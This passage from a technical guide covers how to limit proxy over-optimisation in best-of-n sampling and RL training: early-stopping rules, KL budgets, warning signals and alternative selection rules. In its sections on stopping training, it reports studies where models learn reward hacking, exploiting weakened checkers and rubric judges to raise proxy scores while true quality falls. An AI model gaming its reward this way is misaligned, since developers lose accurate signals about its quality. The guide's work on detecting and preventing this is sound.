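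Each group needs its own gold scores. By the earlier calculation, a margin of error of 0.02 takes about 1,540 prompts per group. If the developer divides 1,500 prompts equally among three groups, the margin in each is 0.035, which is small enough to find large mistakes. In the example, the gold score on hard prompts falls by 0.077 when n rises from 3 to 16, and a margin of that size takes only about 100 prompts. The difference between n = 3 and n = 6 is 0.015, and a margin that small takes more than 2,700. The data can therefore usually support only two or three broad groups, and a group with too little data should keep the shared cap unless its own curve shows a clear decline.

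Damani and colleagues used bins that are close to per-group caps, but for mathematics and code they chose the number of draws as if the system would recognise any correct candidate. A developer with an imperfect scorer can keep the bins and set each cap using the gold scores of the candidates the scorer would select.

The caps may also need revising when the prompts change. If more users start asking hard questions, the caps may still suit each group, but the total number of draws will change, as Damani and colleagues warn for their offline version. If the hard questions themselves change, for example from school algebra to olympiad geometry, the caps may no longer be right. The developer can detect the first problem without gold scores by tracking the share of prompts in each group. To detect the second, the developer has to keep collecting gold scores for a small sample of recent prompts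 in each group.

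## Stopping a training run before true quality falls

Developers can also use a proxy score to train the model itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes outputs, the proxy scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Selection strength is then measured by the number of adjustments or by the KL divergence from the starting model. Developers save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, during training and must choose which one to release.

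Gold scores for the starting model's candidates are a poor guide to when to stop training. If one output in a million has a certain fault, best-of-16 returns that fault at most 16 times in a million. Training has no such limit and can turn the same fault into the model's usual answer. The developer therefore has to collect gold scores for new outputs from each checkpoint, whereas one pool of candidates is enough to evaluate best-of-n at every n.

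Cost matters less than in best-of-n because the developer pays for training only once. If another 100 steps cost $2,000 and the model will answer ten million prompts, the steps are worthwhile when they add more than $0.0002 of value per answer. The main reason to stop training is that quality may fall.

A single checkpoint usually has to serve all prompts. Suppose the gold scores at steps 100, 200 and 300 are 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70 for medical questions and 0.58, 0.56 and 0.46 for legal ones. Step 200 has the best average, 0.61, although medical questions score highest at step 300 and legal ones at step 100. A system that can send each type of question to its best checkpoint would average 0.64.

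### The working procedure

1. Set aside two sets of prompts that training never uses, one for choosing a checkpoint and one for confirming the choice.
2. Save checkpoints at regular intervals, including one before training starts. Have each checkpoint answer the first set of prompts, and get gold scores for the answers.
3. Keep the checkpoint with the highest average gold score so far.
4. Stop when a set number of checkpoints in a row, called the *patience*, have failed to beat it.
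5. Compare the kept checkpoint with the starting model on the second set, since the winning score in step 3 is probably too high, like any selected peak.

If the live system will also use best-of-n, the developer should apply it in steps 2 and 5 so that the gold scores measure the answers users will get.

Testing on new prompts isn't enough to detect a fall in true quality if the proxy also does the scoring. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model for 150 steps against a deliberately weakened checker and also scored every output with an exact checker. On 96 held-out problems, the weakened checker's score ended at 0.940, while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The fall is small for a test of this size, but the gap between the two scores is large. Training against the exact checker instead raised the exact score to an average of 0.871 in two runs.

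Another weakened checker gave every output full marks almost immediately because they all contained the right decision word. With no differences in score, 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. A proxy score that has reached its maximum is therefore another reason to stop training.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a task with a similar blind spot. The model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the checker tests only the last pair. A model that gets only that pair right earns the same reward as one that gets all six pairs right, on new prompts as well as old ones.

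### How long to wait for an improvement

Gold scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose they are 0.52, 0.58, 0.57, 0.61, 0.59, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.59 at steps 100 to 800, and that patience is the number of checkpoints in a row without a new best score before the run stops. With a patience of one, the run stops at step 300 and the developer keeps the checkpoint that scored 0.58. With a patience of three, it stops at step 700 and the developer keeps the one that scored 0.61. A rule that stops the run after two falls in a row would not have stopped it by step 800, because a rise follows every fall. Counting from the best score is safer when the decline is slow and noisy.

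Prechelt's *Early Stopping* compared 14 stopping rules on 1,296 training runs of small neural networks. The networks learned from labelled examples and could overfit, which means improving on the training examples while getting worse on new ones. Some rules stopped training when the error on held-out examples rose a given percentage above its minimum. Others stopped after this error rose several times in a row, measured every five passes through the training data. Every rule returned the network with the lowest held-out error so far.

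| Stopping rule | Training time (2% rule = 1) | Test error above that of the best rule in each run | Runs in which it found the lowest held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% above the minimum | 1.00 | 3.4% | 72% |
| 5% above the minimum | 2.01 | 2.1% | 77% |
| Two rises in a row | 0.77 | 5.5% | 59% |
| Four rises in a row | 1.57 | 2.0% | 67% |
| Eight rises in a row | 3.26 | 1.0% | 76% |

Waiting for eight rises instead of two took about four times as long and lowered the error by about 4%. Prechelt recommends a rule that stops sooner unless an improvement of that size is worth the extra time.

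Under a third group of Prechelt's rules, training continues despite a rise in held-out error while training error is still falling quickly, because held-out error may fall again. This reasoning doesn't carry over to training against a proxy, where a proxy score that rises quickly while the gold score falls is the usual sign that the model is exploiting the proxy's errors.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used simulated reinforcement-learning curves to test a rule that stops training after the held-out score falls twice in a row. In 60% of the simulated runs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. In the others, it kept rising. The rule caught 99.3% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the rising ones. Stopping every run at 65% of its planned length would have cut short 64.5% of the rising ones.

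| Falls in a row before stopping | Runs stopped | Computation spent after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 19.4% |
| 2 | 93 | 26.9% |
| 3 | 57 | 32.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 34.6% |

About 96 runs were due to decline, so the rule that stopped 127 must have stopped about 30 that were not. The rule that waited for four falls almost never stopped a run, because the simulator scored the model only every 15% of the run and few runs had four scores left after the peak. A developer should choose the patience and the scoring interval together. Scoring every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computation, compared with 10% at the 15% interval and less than 1% at 30%.

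More noise makes the rule less reliable. When the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 0.05, the rule missed 11% of the declining runs and stopped 7% of the healthy ones. At 0.12, it missed 30% and stopped 14%. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested the rule on real training runs, and they expect more false alarms if the errors at successive checkpoints are related, which is likely when every checkpoint answers the same prompts.

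### A limit on KL divergence

A *KL budget* stops the run when the KL divergence from the starting model reaches a set limit. The developer can check the divergence at every step because estimating it requires no gold scores, only a sample of the current model's outputs and their probabilities under both models.

A *KL penalty* instead lowers the proxy score during training by a multiple of the divergence. This discourages the model from moving away from its starting point but doesn't determine how far it will go. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) say in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that such penalties reduce exploitation of proxy errors but can also limit useful changes.

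To choose a budget, the developer can run the procedure above once, note the divergence at the best checkpoint, and stop later runs of the same kind at that divergence. The final checkpoint still needs gold scores. *SimHack* (2026) notes that even runs with identical settings start exploiting the proxy at different steps, and the divergence at the best checkpoint may vary too.

The budget limits how far the model moves but not in which direction. Suppose one output in eight opens with a greeting and one in eight contains an invented citation. Training the model either to greet every time or to invent a citation every time, with no other change, uses the same amount of the budget, log 8 or 2.08 nats.

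A budget gives more protection against rare faults than against common ones. If a fault has probability ε in the starting model and q after training, then

q·log(q/ε) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − ε)) ≤ KL.

With a budget of 2.3 nats, a fault that starts in one in ten outputs can spread to all of them, while a fault that starts in one in a million can spread to at most about 20%.

For the same reason, two methods with equal KL divergence can carry different risks. In the earlier example where quality peaked at six candidates, best-of-16 uses 1.84 nats and has an average gold score of 0.643. Accepting the first candidate in the top 16% of ranks also uses 1.84 nats but averages 0.681, because it returns fewer of the overrated candidates at the top. A KL budget taken from best-of-n will also be wrong for reinforcement learning, as the curves Gao and colleagues fitted showed.

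Response length also matters, because a change of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens and 10 nats over 1,000. Prompts can also differ widely from the average. An average of 2 nats could mean 2 nats on every prompt, or 20 nats on one prompt in ten and none on the rest.

### Stopping by the angle between proxy and true reward

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule that needs no gold scores during the run if the developer knows how far the proxy could be from the true reward. They represent each possible version of the model, called a policy, as a point. The point's coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting less. Multiplying each coordinate by the reward for that action in that situation, then adding the results, gives the policy's expected reward.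 The policies together fill a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces and corners, and each corner is a policy that never acts at random.

Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this shape. Training on the proxy first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction. When the policy reaches a face of the shape, it can't go further that way, so it moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. The true reward may rise until the policy reaches the face and fall as it moves along it.

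For example, a model might choose among three answers, A, B and C, whose proxy scores are 0, 2 and 3. Their true scores could be 0, 3 and 1 (case 1) or 1, 0 and 3 (case 2).

| Point in training | Probabilities of A, B, C | Proxy | True reward, case 1 | True reward, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| A reaches zero | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 2.60 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
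| End | 0, 0, 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Once the probability of A is zero, training can only move probability from B to C. That lowers the true reward in case 1 and raises it in case 2. In both cases, the angle between the true reward and the proxy is 60°, so the developer can't tell from the angle which case applies.

The rule stops as soon as some true reward within the known angle θ could fall. Let φ be the angle between the proxy and the direction in which the policy is moving. A true reward within θ of the proxy could be as much as φ + θ away from that direction, and it falls if this exceeds 90°. That is possible exactly when cos φ < sin θ. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is L·cos φ, where L is the length of the proxy's reward vector within the polytope, so the developer stops before the first move for which

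gain in proxy ÷ distance moved < L·sin θ.

In the example, L is 2.16 and the threshold is 1.87. The gain per unit of distance is 2.16 on the first stretch and 0.71 on the second, so training stops when A reaches zero. The true reward is then 1.80 in both cases, while continuing would have given either 1.00 or 3.00. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this is the stopping point with the best worst case, as long as the proxy's gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking. (The loop in their printed pseudocode has the inequality reversed, so anyone implementing the rule should use the version above.)

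Tests of the stopping rule used small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule, and never fell with it. But the rule also stopped many runs that would have kept improving. Compared with training to the end, it lost an average of 10% of the true reward in the random problems, about 30% in ordinary grids and 44% in grids with a cliff to avoid.

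Stopping early often did more harm than good, even in runs where the true reward would otherwise have fallen. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to those runs. The line implies that the rule helps on average only when the fall would exceed about a fifth of the possible range, although the fit is loose. They recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

For a language model, the angle is very hard to know. If we treat a whole response as one action, the cosine of the angle is the correlation between proxy and gold scores within prompts, with every possible response counted equally. Nearly all possible responses are gibberish that the model would never write, whereas a calibration set contains responses it does write, so the correlation in that set is a different quantity. Even a reliable figure might not help much. With a correlation of 0.5, the angle is 60°, and training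 stops once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below 87% of its maximum.

The developer would also have to measure the distance moved, which depends on the change in probability of every possible response. If θ is too large, the rule just stops training sooner than necessary, but if it is too small, quality can fall as far as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expensive evaluations of the true reward, but a developer who can run those evaluations could use them to score the checkpoints directly.

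They also outline a more practical use, in which the developer pauses training when the stopping rule is met, collects gold scores to improve the proxy, and then continues. They prove that this reaches the best policy if each round brings the proxy closer to the true reward and the error shrinks to zero.

### Warning signals for language models

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked two warning signals against a stronger score. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. Each question had a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer, and another language model judged which criteria the answer met. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models used the same rubrics to score the Qwen model's answers to 300 held-out prompts in each subject.

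With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training score rose until the end of training or close to it, while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical conversations, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint.

One signal is the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects. With the weaker judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Calculating it requires the panel at every checkpoint, so it helps explain a decline but doesn't reduce the amount of gold scoring needed.

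The other signal, the *self-internalization gap*, can be measured without the panel. The developer puts the rubric in the model's instructions, samples ten answers per prompt, and measures how much less likely the model would be to write those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, the signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. Because 100 steps is four checkpoints, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per setting, the signal is better for deciding when to get gold scores than for replacing them.

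Neither signal can detect a fault in the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. When the panel judged overall quality without rubrics, it preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but wordier and less accurate. A developer who trains on a rubric should therefore get at least some gold scores from people or models that don't use it.

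The evidence for using output shifts as a stopping signal is weaker. Miao and colleagues use the internal representation of a specially trained reward model to measure how far each response is from the starting model's typical responses. They flag a response if its distance would occur less than 1% of the time by chance, and use the share of flagged responses as the signal. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the proxy stood out as outliers, but GPT-4 decided which responses were exploiting it. An unusual response can also be unusually good, so a rising share is a reason to get gold scores but doesn't prove that quality has fallen.

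Disagreement among several models is another proposed signal. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that reduces the reward where value estimates or simulated human ratings disagree. The method cut the exploitation of faulty rewards by up to 93.6% in tests on grid worlds and simulated robots, not language models. It also relies on the proxy's errors being larger where disagreement is greater, which isn't true of errors that the models share.

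*SimHack* aims to predict reward hacking before training begins by learning from a few reference runs and simulating how other training settings would behave. It defines the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs exploit the proxy. Predicting that step may help a developer compare settings, but it is a late point to stop because average quality can peak long before it.

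Developers can test any of these signals on their own task by recording it during one run with gold-scored checkpoints. If the signal doesn't change direction near the peak in the gold score, they have little reason to rely on it in the next run.

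## Selection rules that depend less on the number of candidates

Some researchers propose changing the selection rule instead of searching for the right n. If the rule doesn't favour high scores more strongly as the pool grows, extra candidates can't make it select more strongly for the proxy's errors.

The earlier example with the rank curve Q(u) = 0.4 + 0.4u − 0.3u²⁰ is a convenient test. Under best-of-n, its average gold score peaks at 0.674 when n = 6, then falls towards 0.5 as n grows.

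### Choosing at random, weighted by score

*Soft best-of-n* draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ·score). At λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely to be picked. At λ = 2, a candidate that scores one point higher than another is 7.4 times as likely to be picked. As λ increases further, the rule approaches best-of-n.

For a fixed λ, the output distribution stops changing once n is large. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that if scores lie between 0 and R, the KL divergence from a single draw is at most

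log(n/(1 + (n − 1)·e^(−λR))),

which never exceeds λR. With λ = 2 and R = 1, the divergence stays below 2 nats at any n, while best-of-1,000 reaches 5.9.

The table gives the average gold score in the example when the pool is very large and the score is the candidate's rank.

| λ | 2 | 7 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gold score | 0.632 | 0.667 | 0.632 | 0.579 |

Quality no longer depends on n, but it now peaks at a particular value of λ. Even there, it is slightly lower than with best-of-6, which needs only six candidates.

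Aminian and colleagues also bound the *regret*, which is how far the average gold score falls short of the best response the model could produce. For soft best-of-n, the regret is at most

√ε(λ)·(√Cₚ + √C₉) + 2R·√(½·log(1 + (Cₚ − 1)/n)) + log(C₉)/λ.

Here C₉ is one divided by the probability that a single draw has the highest possible gold score, and Cₚ is the same for the proxy score. The quantity ε(λ) is an average of the proxy's squared errors that gives large errors more weight as λ grows. Drawing more candidates shrinks only the middle term. Raising λ shrinks the last term but increases the first, so an intermediate λ can be best when the proxy makes errors. With a perfect proxy, the first term is zero, and best-of-n has the smallest bound.

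The bound for best-of-n doesn't rise with n either, because it already assumes the largest error the proxy makes on any response. It therefore can't show where quality peaks, and a smaller bound for soft best-of-n doesn't prove that its answers are better. In an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model and a language-model judge, Aminian and colleagues found that quality declined at large n with a weak reward model and that soft best-of-n reduced the decline.

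A developer who sets λ also has to consider the reward model's units, since multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. Using ranks instead of scores avoids this. When Gui and colleagues tested rank-based soft selection on the 65 pairs of task and reward model, it gained 0.0068 in accuracy over best-of-32, close to the gain from their held-out caps. The interval for the difference between soft selection and the caps runs from −0.0003 to 0.0036. On the six failing pairs, soft selection gained 0.0916, again about as much as the caps.

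### A random number of candidates

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which has one. The system draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many candidates and returns the highest scorer. If the scores are uniform, as ranks are, the winner's score u has density

(μu + 1)·e^(μ(u − 1)).

Best-of-Poisson produces almost the same distribution that soft best-of-n approaches with a very large pool, but it needs only μ + 1 candidates on average. When the two distributions have the same average score, their KL divergences from a single draw differ by at most 0.007 nats. The exponential distribution that soft best-of-n approaches is also the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so a developer can use Best-of-Poisson to preview different penalties without training a model for each.

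However, it doesn't protect against a large μ. In the example, quality peaks at 0.669 when μ is about 5.6 and drops to 0.578 at μ = 50. Khalaf and colleagues therefore use HedgeTune to set μ, as they do for n.

### InferenceTimePessimism

Exponential weights can still favour the highest scores very strongly. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, replace them with weights that rise in a straight line. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, makes a response with score s

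max(0, (s − t)/β)

times as likely as it is in a single draw. The developer sets β, and the system computes the cutoff t from a pool of candidates so that the new probabilities add up to one. This requires

E[(s − t)₊] = β,

which is the equation for the reservation value with β in place of the cost. The sequential rule accepts any candidate above the cutoff, whereas InferenceTimePessimism accepts it with a probability proportional to how far above the cutoff it is.

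In the same example, with ranks as scores and β = 0.08, the cutoff is 0.6, a candidate at rank 0.8 has a 50% chance of acceptance, and the system accepts one candidate in five on average. The average gold score is 0.683, higher than with best-of-6. It falls to 0.639 with β = 0.5 and to 0.618 with β = 0.005, so β also has a best value.

The linear weights come from maximising the average proxy score minus β times a *chi-squared divergence*. This penalty grows with the square of how many times more likely the rule makes a response, so it is large for rules that rely on very rare responses. It also limits the number of candidates needed. If the scores range from 0 to R and R/β is 10, sampling from the linear weights takes on the order of ten candidates, ignoring a logarithmic factor, while sampling exactly from exponential weights can take e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

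#### Why best-of-n can fall short even at the ideal n

Huang and colleagues measure the proxy's error ε as the root-mean-square difference between proxy and gold scores over ordinary draws. They compare each rule with a good target policy, a hypothetical model that answers better than the real one. Its *coverage* C is the average, over the target's own responses, of how many times more likely the target is to give that response than the real model. With scores between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee for best-of-n is a loss of at most

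C/n + ε·√n.

The first term is the risk that the pool has no response as good as the target's. The second is the damage from proxy errors. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the proxy is wrong only about the top 1% of its ranking, where it overrates every response by 0.1. The root-mean-square error is then 0.01. Best-of-100 returns one of these responses 63% of the time, so it can lose about as much as the second term, 0.1.

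With C = 10, the first term is also 0.1 at n = 100, and changing n in either direction increases one of the two losses. InferenceTimePessimism with the ideal β guarantees a loss of at most about ε·√C, or 0.03, and Huang and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee much less. The relative gap between the two methods grows as the reward model improves. If ε falls to an eighth of its value, the guaranteed bound on the loss falls to an eighth for InferenceTimePessimism but only to a quarter for best-of-n at its ideal n.

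Best-of-n matches the better rate under a stricter condition called *uniform coverage*, which uses the largest ratio of the target's probability to the model's, instead of the average ratio. The largest ratio can be far above the average. Suppose the target gives a certain kind of response 1% of the time and the model gives it once in 100,000 draws. The ratio for those responses is 1,000, but the average is about 11. A guarantee based on the largest ratio would be useless here at any practical n.

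When answers are either right or wrong, the difference disappears. Suppose the model is right with probability p, and the target gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the model gives them. Then every ratio is 1/p, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to the best possible.

#### What the experiments compare

Huang and colleagues tested both rules on questions with right or wrong answers. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. Each cell gives the result for InferenceTimePessimism with its best β, then the result for best-of-8,192.

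| Task | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | ArmoRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU, maths and chemistry | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism scored higher than best-of-n in eight of the 12 cells, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also pairs a tuned β with a very large, untuned n, so it measures the harm of setting n far too high. It doesn't show that InferenceTimePessimism beats best-of-n at a good n.

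The ideal β depends on C and ε, which a developer rarely knows. Huang and colleagues still consider β easier to set than n, because once β is chosen, a larger pool can't push the loss above a fixed limit. Quality can still fall as n grows if it starts out better than that limit guarantees.

### The dispute over win rate

Sriraman and Block, by contrast, prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any rule can be, up to a logarithmic factor, when the aim is a high *win rate*. The win rate is the probability that the selected response has a higher gold score than a fresh draw, with ties counted as half.

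The two results are compatible because one concerns win rate and the other average gold score. Suppose a single draw always has a gold score of 0.5. A rule that always returns 0.51 wins every comparison but averages only 0.51. A rule that returns 0.9 half the time and 0.4 the other half wins only half its comparisons but averages 0.65. In Huang and colleagues' proof, the cases where best-of-n does poorly depend on a few rare responses with extreme gold scores, and each of these counts as only one win or loss in a win rate.

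Sriraman and Block also use a different measure of the proxy's error: how often it ranks two ordinary draws differently from the gold score. They argue that this measure suits reward models, which usually learn from comparisons and whose scores have no natural scale. But a proxy can rank nearly all pairs correctly and still be wrong about a few disastrous responses, so a small error of this kind doesn't guarantee a high average gold score.

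The choice between the two results therefore depends on the developer's aim. Win rate suits a chat product that people judge by preference. If a few answers could do serious harm, the average gold score is the better guide, provided the gold scores reflect the harm. For right-or-wrong answers the two aims coincide, and so do the two papers' conclusions. In both papers, best-of-n can lose quality when n is too large.

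#### Drawing from the top share

To prevent that loss, Sriraman and Block propose picking uniformly at random from the top 1/M of the pool. With M = 4 and 40 candidates, for example, the system picks one of the ten highest scorers. Here are the average gold scores in the running example.

| Candidates drawn | 4 | 8 | 40 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.590 | 0.513 |
| Random choice from the top quarter | 0.670 | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.693 |

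In this example the rule does better than the other two because it never gives the highest scorers more weight than the rest of the top quarter. If the proxy were accurate even for the highest scorers, weighting them this way would limit quality.

The new rule needs a large pool only to estimate where the top quarter begins. If that cutoff is already known, the earlier rule of accepting the first candidate above rank 0.75 gives exactly the distribution that the new rule approaches. It takes four draws on average instead of hundreds.

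M replaces n as the selection strength. The guaranteed shortfall in win rate is proportional to

E_M + M·ε₂ + 1/n,

where ε₂ is the proxy's pairwise error and E_M measures how much of the target policy lies beyond the reach of a rule that can make responses at most M times as likely. Only the last term depends on n, and it shrinks. But in the example, raising M from 4 to 20 lowers quality from 0.693 to 0.602 with a very large pool. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method where a decline at large n isn't a concern, since their variant needs tuning as well.

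They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can do far worse than their variant, which uses only the ranking of the scores, when measured by win rate. InferenceTimePessimism uses the scores' numerical values, so rescaling them can change what it selects even when the ranking stays the same.

### Adjusting caution to the response or the prompt

A rule can also be more cautious with unfamiliar responses. The developer trains a second model to predict a feature of typical responses, such as the reward model's internal representation of them. If its prediction is poor, the response is probably unlike those the reward model handles well, and the system subtracts a penalty:

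corrected score = score − w·prediction error.

Suppose one candidate scores 5 with a prediction error of 0.2, and another scores 6 with an error of 1.5. With w = 1, their corrected scores are 4.8 and 4.5, so the first is selected. With w = 0.5, they are 4.9 and 5.25, so the second is selected. The developer needs gold scores to know which weight is better. The penalty also doesn't detect mistakes that look ordinary, and it may reject an excellent answer because it is unusual.

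Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, instead adjust the rule for each prompt. They give a candidate with score r, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the weight

(1 + (α − 1)·r/λ)^(1/(α − 1)).

As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight of soft best-of-n. At α = 2 it is linear. The system chooses α from the shape of the top scores:

κ = average of log(gap of candidate K + 1 ÷ gap of candidate i) over the top K candidates,

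α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where a candidate's gap is its distance below the maximum score of 1. This is a *Hill estimate*, a standard way to measure the tail of a distribution.

Suppose K = 3 and κ₀ = 0.1. If the four highest-scoring candidates have gaps of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, κ is 1.39, α is 1.93 and the weights are nearly linear. If the gaps are 0.36, 0.38, 0.39 and 0.40, κ is 0.06, α is 1.38 and the weights favour high scores more strongly. κ describes how proxy scores approach their maximum. Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, but it does not measure how often the proxy makes extreme errors.

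The method was tested with up to 1,024 candidates on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions. It generally avoided the decline of best-of-n and reached higher gold scores than the paper's version of InferenceTimePessimism. According to the printed formula, that version chooses candidates in proportion to their scores, without subtracting a cutoff. A candidate that scores 1 is therefore only twice as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.5, whatever the setting. If the experiments used this formula, their results understate what the original method can do.

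In Best-of-Tails, the developer chooses λ, κ₀ and K. Hsu and colleagues warn that the tail estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates and can mislead when the scores form several clusters. In most of their experiments, they set κ₀ to the median κ across prompts, which gives half the prompts an α above 1.5 even if the reward model is perfect.

#### Can the scores alone reveal the risk?

Best-of-Tails estimates the risk from proxy scores, but a good proxy and a bad one can produce the same scores. For example, the ten highest-scoring programs might all work in one pool and all be broken in another pool with identical scores. Every score-based measure gives the same result for both pools. The shape of the score distribution can help only if, for the reward models in use, it happens to correlate with errors among the highest-scoring candidates.

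Gui and colleagues found no sign of such a link in their data. Their score-spread measure had an AUC of 0.355, with an interval from 0.133 to 0.589, so it may be no better or worse than guessing. However, they measured spread rather than the Hill estimate, and they couldn't run a controlled comparison with Best-of-Tails because their data lacked the information needed to scale each reward model's scores to a known maximum. The result is a reason to check Best-of-Tails against gold scores before relying on it, but it doesn't show that the method fails.

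### Letting the candidates vote

Majority voting ignores the proxy, so the proxy's errors can't affect it. It can still lose accuracy as n grows, for example when each candidate is correct with probability 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.45 on the other half, and all wrong candidates for a prompt give the same answer.

| Candidates voting | 1 | 5 | 11 | 101 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easier prompts | 0.900 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |
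| Accuracy on harder prompts | 0.450 | 0.407 | 0.367 | 0.156 | 0 |
| Average | 0.675 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.578 | 0.500 |

With unlimited votes, the accuracy of majority voting equals the share of prompts whose most common answer is correct. This limit is called *Best-of-∞*. An adaptive version approaches it by drawing candidates until a statistical test identifies the most common answer with a target level of confidence. If only two answers are possible and every split between them is equally likely beforehand, four matching answers in a row give 97% confidence that the leading answer is the more common one. A split of seven to three gives only 89%, so a system with a 95% target would draw more candidates.

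That confidence is about which answer the model gives most often, and that answer may be wrong. In the table, a very strict target would bring average accuracy down to nearly 0.5. The developer still has to choose the target, and should check it against gold scores.

Other rules combine votes with proxy scores. Suppose six candidates, from lowest to highest score, give the answers 15, 12, 12, 12, 15 and 9. Voting returns 12 and best-of-6 returns 9.

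*Majority of the Bests* applies best-of-m to many groups of m candidates drawn from the pool and returns the answer that wins most often. With groups of two, the answer 12 wins in six of the 15 possible pairs, 9 in five and 15 in four, so the rule returns 12. With groups of three, 9 wins in ten of the 20 possible groups, so the rule returns 9. Groups of one give ordinary voting and a group of all six gives best-of-6, so m sets the selection strength.

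*Best-of-Majority* discards answers that too few candidates gave, then returns the highest-scoring answer left. It returns 15 when the minimum is two votes and 12 when the minimum is three. The minimum excludes a single overrated candidate, but it also excludes a correct answer that the model finds only once.

All of these rules need a way to tell when two candidates agree. That is easy for numbers and multiple-choice answers. For programs, the system can again compare outputs on the same inputs. Essays and open-ended advice rarely match exactly, so a developer would first have to group them by meaning, which can introduce new errors.
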